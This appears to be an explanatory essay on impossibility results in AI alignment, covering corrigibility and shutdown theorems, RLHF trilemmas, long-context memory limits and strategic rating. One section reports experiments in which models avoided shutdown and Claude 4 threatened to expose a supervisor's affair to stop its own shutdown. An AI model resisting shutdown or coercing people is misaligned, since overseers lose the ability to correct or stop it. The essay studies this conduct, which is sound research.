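Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average, for instance if its overseer approves bad plans. His design benefits people if the overseer switches the agent off whenever its plan looks worse than stopping, and if stopping is acceptable on average. Developers would also have to train the five objectives from data, which introduces errors. In a single round, the chance of a safety failure is at most a constant times the size of those errors, so small errors cause few failures. Developers would still need a way to measure the errors in untested situations.

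### Can the top objective crowd out the rest?

In a strict ranking, a lower objective matters only when the options tie on everything above it. Critics of Nayebi's design pointed out that exact ties are rare when outcomes are uncertain. If one plan gives a 99.99990% chance of remaining under human control and another gives 99.99991%, the agent must choose the second, even if it does nothing for the task. An agent could spend all its effort on such tiny improvements.

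The objection doesn't apply to the agent as Nayebi defines it, because its upper objectives are tests of a single step, not forecasts of the distant future. The agent either waits or it doesn't, and its statements are either true or false. Many actions can therefore get full marks on the upper objectives, which leaves the task to decide between them. It is less clear that developers could train a real model to treat safety as a series of one-step tests, since a capable model also predicts what people will do next.

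### Few values and short checks

Nayebi chose a short list of objectives because he had also proved limits on long ones. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation in which *N* participants, both people and AI systems, must reach approximate agreement on *M* objectives. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

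*M* *N*² log(1/ε)

where ε is the largest disagreement they will tolerate. The limit holds even if every participant is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. Twice as many objectives need twice as many bits, and twice as many participants need four times as many.

By itself, this bound can be manageable. For 1,000 objectives, 1,000 participants and a tolerance of 1%, it is about 7 billion bits, ignoring an unknown constant. That is less than a gigabyte, though it would be a lot for people to supply by answering questions. The number of bits becomes impossibly large if every situation needs its own objective. Nayebi also proved a stronger bound for conversations in which each message changes beliefs only a little and the participants establish shared starting beliefs in a particular way. This bound includes a term that grows with the number of possible situations, and just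 50 yes-or-no facts produce about 10¹⁵ situations.

Checking a finished agent has a limit similar to Rice's theorem, also proved using the halting problem. If an attacker may have altered the agent in any way, no algorithm can always determine whether it will ever break the rules of corrigibility. However, Nayebi proved that a randomized check is feasible over a limited number of steps, and that cryptography could let outsiders confirm the result without seeing the agent's internal workings. People would have to repeat the check to cover later steps.

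### Do real models fit the premises?

Thornley's theorems are about agents with orderly preferences, and a safe agent must violate at least one of their premises. Violating premises isn't enough to make an agent safe, because an agent can violate several and still resist shutdown, for instance by resisting at random half the time. So if trained models choose erratically, a critic could say that the theorems don't describe them, but erratic preferences alone wouldn't make the models safe.

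The untrained language models in Cullen and colleagues' experiments only partly fit the premises. When Qwen chose between trajectories of different lengths, it put an average probability of 99.5% on the longer one. That is close to the firm preference in the theorems, although in the published example the longer trajectory also had the higher score. On questions with probabilities, influencing shutdown always raised the average score, so a consistent maximizer would have done it every time. But it was the more likely answer on only 59% of these questions for Qwen and 53% for Llama. Both are small models, and larger ones may be more consistent.

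Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested larger models on shutdown itself. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%.

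Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then made the instructions clearer for three leading models. Resistance disappeared when they told the models that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when they said the shutdown was to replace the model with a more capable system. An agent with a settled preference for running longer should have resisted being replaced at least as much. In this test, the models seem to have been weighing two conflicting instructions. That is harder to say of another experiment, in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

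Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from single studies in which no real harm was at stake. The same caution applies to the reassuring results. All these models are also much less capable than the strongest ones of late 2026.

Thorstad mainly disputes the premise that the agent has no objection to tampering. A dog that likes to eat rubbish may still drop it when its owner says so. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request also gives the agent information, since the people making it may have seen a danger that the agent missed. Thornley's model includes no such request, so it leaves out something that designers can vary, which is one of the warning signs from the history of perceptrons.

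Thornley doubts that anyone could confirm that a model's respect for such requests is general and strong enough. By the theorem on patience, an agent may be willing to give up a lot to find a form of tampering that its training didn't cover. Thorstad replies that Thornley is already assuming an agent willing to cause a catastrophe after people have urged it to stop. They therefore disagree about how far the results of training carry over to new situations.

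A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár gives a pessimistic answer to that question, but its premise is much less plausible than Thornley's. They assume that training gives no information about how an agent will behave in states it has never encountered, so every goal consistent with its training is equally likely. Under that assumption, they can construct situations in which most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad points out that real models generalize, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

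None of these experiments directly tests whether untrained models have complete preferences. Llama chose partly at random between short and long trajectories even before its training, which could mean either that it had preference gaps or that its answers were noisy. Researchers could test this by finding two trajectories that a model chooses about equally often, improving one slightly, and checking whether the choice stays random.

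## Three-way trade-off claims about language models

The shutdown theorems depend on many conditions. Since 2025, several papers on language models have instead adopted the "pick two of three" form of the CAP theorem. Such a claim gives a builder options only if each property can be weakened separately and someone has worked out what is lost by weakening it.

### Many people's values, robustness and cost

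Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, argue that for large and varied populations no version of this method can have all three of these properties:

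- Representativeness: the reward model's estimate of how much people value the chatbot's behaviour, averaged over the whole population, is within ε of the truth.
- Robustness: when something disturbs the system, such as corrupted training data or a change in its users, the chatbot keeps an acceptable average value with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Tractability: the data and computing needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

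They write that having the first two takes a number of operations that grows as 2^*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context of a request. For *d* = 50, 2^*d* is about 10¹⁵.

They describe this as proved, but they give only an informal statement and a sketch for each pair of properties, so it is closer to a conjecture. (Nayebi's lower bounds on reaching agreement about many objectives are proper theorems.) The sketches also rely on stricter requirements than the definitions. Representativeness is defined only in terms of an average, so a chatbot that pleases 90% of people and offends the rest would pass, provided the reward model predicted the average correctly. If each person's value for a finished chatbot lies between 0 and 1, a random sample of about 40,000 people gives the average to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, whether the population is a million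 or eight billion. Training a chatbot against the estimate takes more data than that, but nothing in the definition explains why the resources needed would grow exponentially. Robustness is defined using randomly drawn disturbances, but the argument that it takes so many resources requires the chatbot to withstand the worst one.

The recommendations are more useful than the theorem. Sahoo and colleagues suggest representing a core of about 30 values drawn from human rights, defending against about 100 realistic scenarios instead of every possible one, or committing very large resources where the stakes justify it, as in medical diagnosis. They want developers to record their choice before training. They also say developers should have to disclose each system's estimated ε for different demographic groups, its certified δ against named kinds of attack, and how they divided their alignment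 budget.

Users can't see whose opinions shaped a chatbot, so disclosure would help them even if the trilemma turned out to be false. But a developer would struggle to report ε, since that requires knowing what the population values. The limit also doesn't constrain developers yet. By the paper's rough estimate, current systems learn from about a thousand samples with ε around 0.3, which leaves "vast room for improvement". A developer can recruit more varied raters today without this result forcing a loss of robustness. Sahoo and colleagues reasonably worry that companies will cite the trilemma as an excuse for biased systems.

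### Questions without a single answer

Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, conjectures that strong correctness, strict unbiasedness and decisive usefulness conflict when a question is underdetermined, meaning that the information in it fits more than one answer. An answer is strongly correct if it follows from that information, strictly unbiased if it favours no candidate without a reason in the question, and decisively useful if it picks one candidate.

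Venugopal's main example is a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, and student B has 8.7 and severe need. Who should receive it? Suppose the model gives grades a weight of α and need a weight of 1 − α. With grades divided by 10, moderate need counted as 0.5 and severe need as 1, the scores are:

A: 0.95α + 0.5(1 − α)

B: 0.87α + 1(1 − α)

A wins only if α is above about 0.86. But if the model rescales each measure so that the student who scores higher on it gets 1 and the other gets 0, A wins whenever α is above 0.5. So a user who says that grades should count for 70% still hasn't determined which student wins.

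The conjecture follows from the definitions, so it needs no further proof. If the information doesn't settle a question, no decisive answer follows from it, so every decisive answer fails the test of strong correctness. Venugopal's formal argument also counts every decisive answer as biased. In such cases, a model that answers decisively therefore can't keep either correctness or non-bias by giving up the other. Its only two options are to decide and lose both, or not to decide.

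The formal argument is also stricter than the earlier definition of bias, which only forbids presenting one candidate as preferable without stating an assumption. A model could pick a winner by coin toss, say that it had done so, and still satisfy that definition. Venugopal doesn't consider lotteries, though designers of voting rules have long used them in this way.

As with RLHF, Venugopal's advice is better than the trilemma. It proposes weaker versions of all three properties, which are an answer that is correct given a stated criterion, no hidden criteria, and help that falls short of a decision. The model could say that A should get the scholarship if the aim is to reward grades, and B if the aim is to relieve need. Venugopal would have models answer directly when only one answer fits, ask for clarification when the user has given no criterion, answer conditionally when several criteria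 are plausible, and recommend with stated assumptions when the user needs a decision. The scholarship question fits at least two of these cases. A developer would still have to decide when a follow-up question is worth the user's time, and the paper has no data on that.

### Remembering a long text

*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026) proves that no model can combine efficiency, compactness and recall. Efficiency means that the work done for each new token (a word or piece of a word) doesn't grow with the length of the text. Compactness means that the model's memory doesn't grow with the length either. Recall means that the number of facts the model can retrieve grows in proportion to the length.

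In the proof, a fact is a key paired with a random value from a vocabulary of *V* tokens. To return the value with probability 1 − ε, the memory must hold at least (1 − ε) log₂ *V* − 1 bits about it. The values are independent, so the memory needs that many bits for each one. A memory of *q* bits can therefore support at most

*n* = *q* / ((1 − ε) log₂ *V* − 1)

pairs, however long the text. If *q* is fixed, recall can't keep up.

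The conflict in this argument is between a small memory and good recall. Efficiency plays no part in it, because a model that did unlimited work on each token would face the same limit. To fill the third side of the triangle, Zhou describes a model with a small memory that rereads the whole text for every question. The text still has to be stored somewhere, but Zhou doesn't count it as memory.

Zhou classified 52 designs by analysis and trained small versions of five to compare with the bound. With texts of 64 tokens and a vocabulary of 32, they recalled this many pairs with at least 90% accuracy:

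| Design | Memory in bits | Pairs recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer (keeps a record of every token) | 524,288 | 16 |
| Hybrid (half its layers keep such a record) | 589,824 | 16 |
| GLA (fixed memory) | 65,536 | 4 |
| Linear Transformer (fixed memory) | 65,536 | 1 |
| Mamba (fixed memory) | 65,536 | 1 |

For a memory of 65,536 bits, the bound is 18,724 pairs. But the task's rules allow only 20 pairs in a text of 64 tokens, so no result in this table could have exceeded the bound. Across all the tests of the bound, the models reached less than 0.1% of it.

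With a realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a million pairs need about 14 million bits, or less than two megabytes. So a shortage of bits doesn't explain why the small models forgot so much. Zhou notes that the bound assumes perfect encoding, and that models also use their memory for other things. A builder who thought the theorem explained the poor recall might give up on compact designs that could still improve a lot.

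One of Zhou's experiments shows builders roughly what they gain and give up by adding attention layers, which keep a record of every token. In a four-layer model reading 32 tokens, Mamba layers alone recalled one pair. Replacing one Mamba layer with an attention layer raised this to seven, and replacing two raised it to ten, the most that Zhou tested. Each replacement also required more memory and computing. Zhou therefore recommends full attention or a hybrid for questions about long documents, and fixed memory for small devices and live streams.

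### A conclusion that follows from definitions

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) is much less useful to a builder. Yao argues from two definitions that a "safety-critical AI system" is logically impossible. Yao defines safety-critical engineering as relying on a list of every way a system can fail, and AI as technology for domains where nobody can make such a list. Nothing can meet both definitions, so the conclusion holds whatever anyone builds.

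Neither definition matches ordinary use. Yao calls commercial aviation humanity's best safety-critical system and credits its record to a century of learning from fatal crashes, so its engineers had not listed every failure in advance. Yao also cites Reluplex, a method for proving properties of neural networks in specific, bounded problems. Most people would call those networks AI, even though somebody could state exactly what they must not do. A safety proof also doesn't always need a list of failures, since Astrée's proof for Airbus covered every possible run at once.

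Yao backs the argument with five "pillars", and the geometric one is mistaken. Yao claims that safe networks have measure zero, so randomly chosen parameters would produce one with probability zero. A network counts as safe if it keeps a margin of at least ε from its decision boundary. Yao argues that a small change to the parameters can always reduce the margin. But the margin varies continuously, as Yao's own proof assumes, so a network whose margin is comfortably above ε stays safe after any small enough change. All networks close enough to it are therefore safe too, and the set of safe networks does not have measure zero. In Yao's experiment with 50,000 random policies, 0.372% met a looser safety threshold, or about one in 270, so even blind search would find one quickly.

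The pillar about verification is sounder. Yao shows that checking whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as checking whether a logical formula is always true. No known method solves either problem quickly in every case. This limit resembles Rice's theorem and leaves similar ways out. Yao lists three: restricting the system until checking is feasible, accepting a risk that only testing can estimate, or finding designs that are safe by construction. Yao doesn't say how much each option would give up, and the existence of these options is hard to reconcile with the claim of logical impossibility. Yao even introduces the discussion of these barriers by writing, "This is not a declaration of impossibility".

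### When raters vote strategically

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the limit on strategy-proof voting rules, applies to RLHF much more directly, because the people who compare answers are in effect voting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in an idealized case with unlimited comparisons, the standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Many developers first reduce the raters' votes on each pair of answers to the majority verdict. This changes the voting rule from Borda's to Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins.

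Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how a rater can exploit a method that maximizes total satisfaction. In a version of their example, a chatbot can give one of two answers:

| | Brevity | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 |

One rater cares only about brevity and the other only about detail. If both are honest, A's total value is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which beats B's 0.75, and the first rater gets 0.5. Now suppose the first rater makes comparisons as if they disliked detail as much as they like brevity. A then seems to be worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to them, so its total drops to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater now gets 0.75 and the second gets nothing.

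Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with *k* raters, any strategy-proof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, however much data it has. For 100 raters, that is 1%. Their proof turns the training method into a voting rule, which must then follow a single rater or choose between two fixed answers. If it follows one rater, the other 99 may get almost nothing even when another answer would have pleased them all. The bound doesn't describe typical cases, but the worst case is also bad for an existing method that isn't strategy-proof. A single rater can make its results almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that no rater really cares about.

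Kleine Buening and colleagues relaxed two premises. They accepted a small incentive to lie and assumed that the chatbot can vary each feature of its answers independently. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and allows for uncertainty by assuming the worst plausible values. In the simplest case, ignoring that uncertainty, this is a majority vote on whether to turn each feature up or down. The first rater's lie about detail would then affect only detail, which that rater doesn't care about. The lie worked earlier because the two answers bundled brevity and detail together, as real answers often do.

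With *d* features and *n* comparisons from each rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*d*/*n*). The loss in average satisfaction is at most on the order of

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

if each rater's comparisons cover the relevant answers well. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. With ten times as many raters, each must make 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing, which is 1,000 times as much work in total. The first term also depends on the median rater resembling the average one. If two raters slightly want more detail and a third strongly wants less, the median sides with the two, although the average favours the third.

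*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) suggests that ordinary RLHF may sometimes be nearly strategy-proof already. According to the paper, raters can manipulate RLHF partly by misstating how strongly they prefer an answer, which shows up in how consistently they choose it. If they always pick the answer they prefer, only the direction of their choices matters. In the paper's model, RLHF approaches a strategy-proof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote, and the difference shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive.

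Developers could also use payments to encourage honest feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes training methods based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes that services such as the navigation app Waze adjust the weight of each rater's feedback over repeated rounds. In an earlier scheme of this kind, the platform tried to identify the most accurate rater. That makes sense for traffic reports, but there may be no most accurate rater when people disagree about values.

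### Use in real systems

None of the five main papers names a deployed system built using its result, though developers may have used some of these results since. Sahoo and colleagues do not name a company that has made the disclosures they want, and Venugopal does not report a model that follows the proposed policy. Yao does not describe a system designed around the paper's three paths. Kleine Buening and colleagues support their median method with proofs but do not test it on a language model.

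The long-context triangle comes closest to describing real engineering decisions, but engineers made those decisions before anyone had stated the theorem. Jamba, released in 2024, has roughly one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and Nemotron-H replaced 92% of its attention layers in 2025. Zhou credits a 2024 study by Arora and colleagues with having already measured the trade-off between recall and speed.

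The training method called Nash learning from human feedback is designed to find a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. In simple cases, this is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries, and Halpern and colleagues report that several recent training methods follow the same template. They also give a lower bound on the average satisfaction that any method using only anonymous comparisons must lose in the worst case, and Nash learning essentially achieves that bound. However, it is not strategy-proof, by Gibbard's theorem about rules that use chance.
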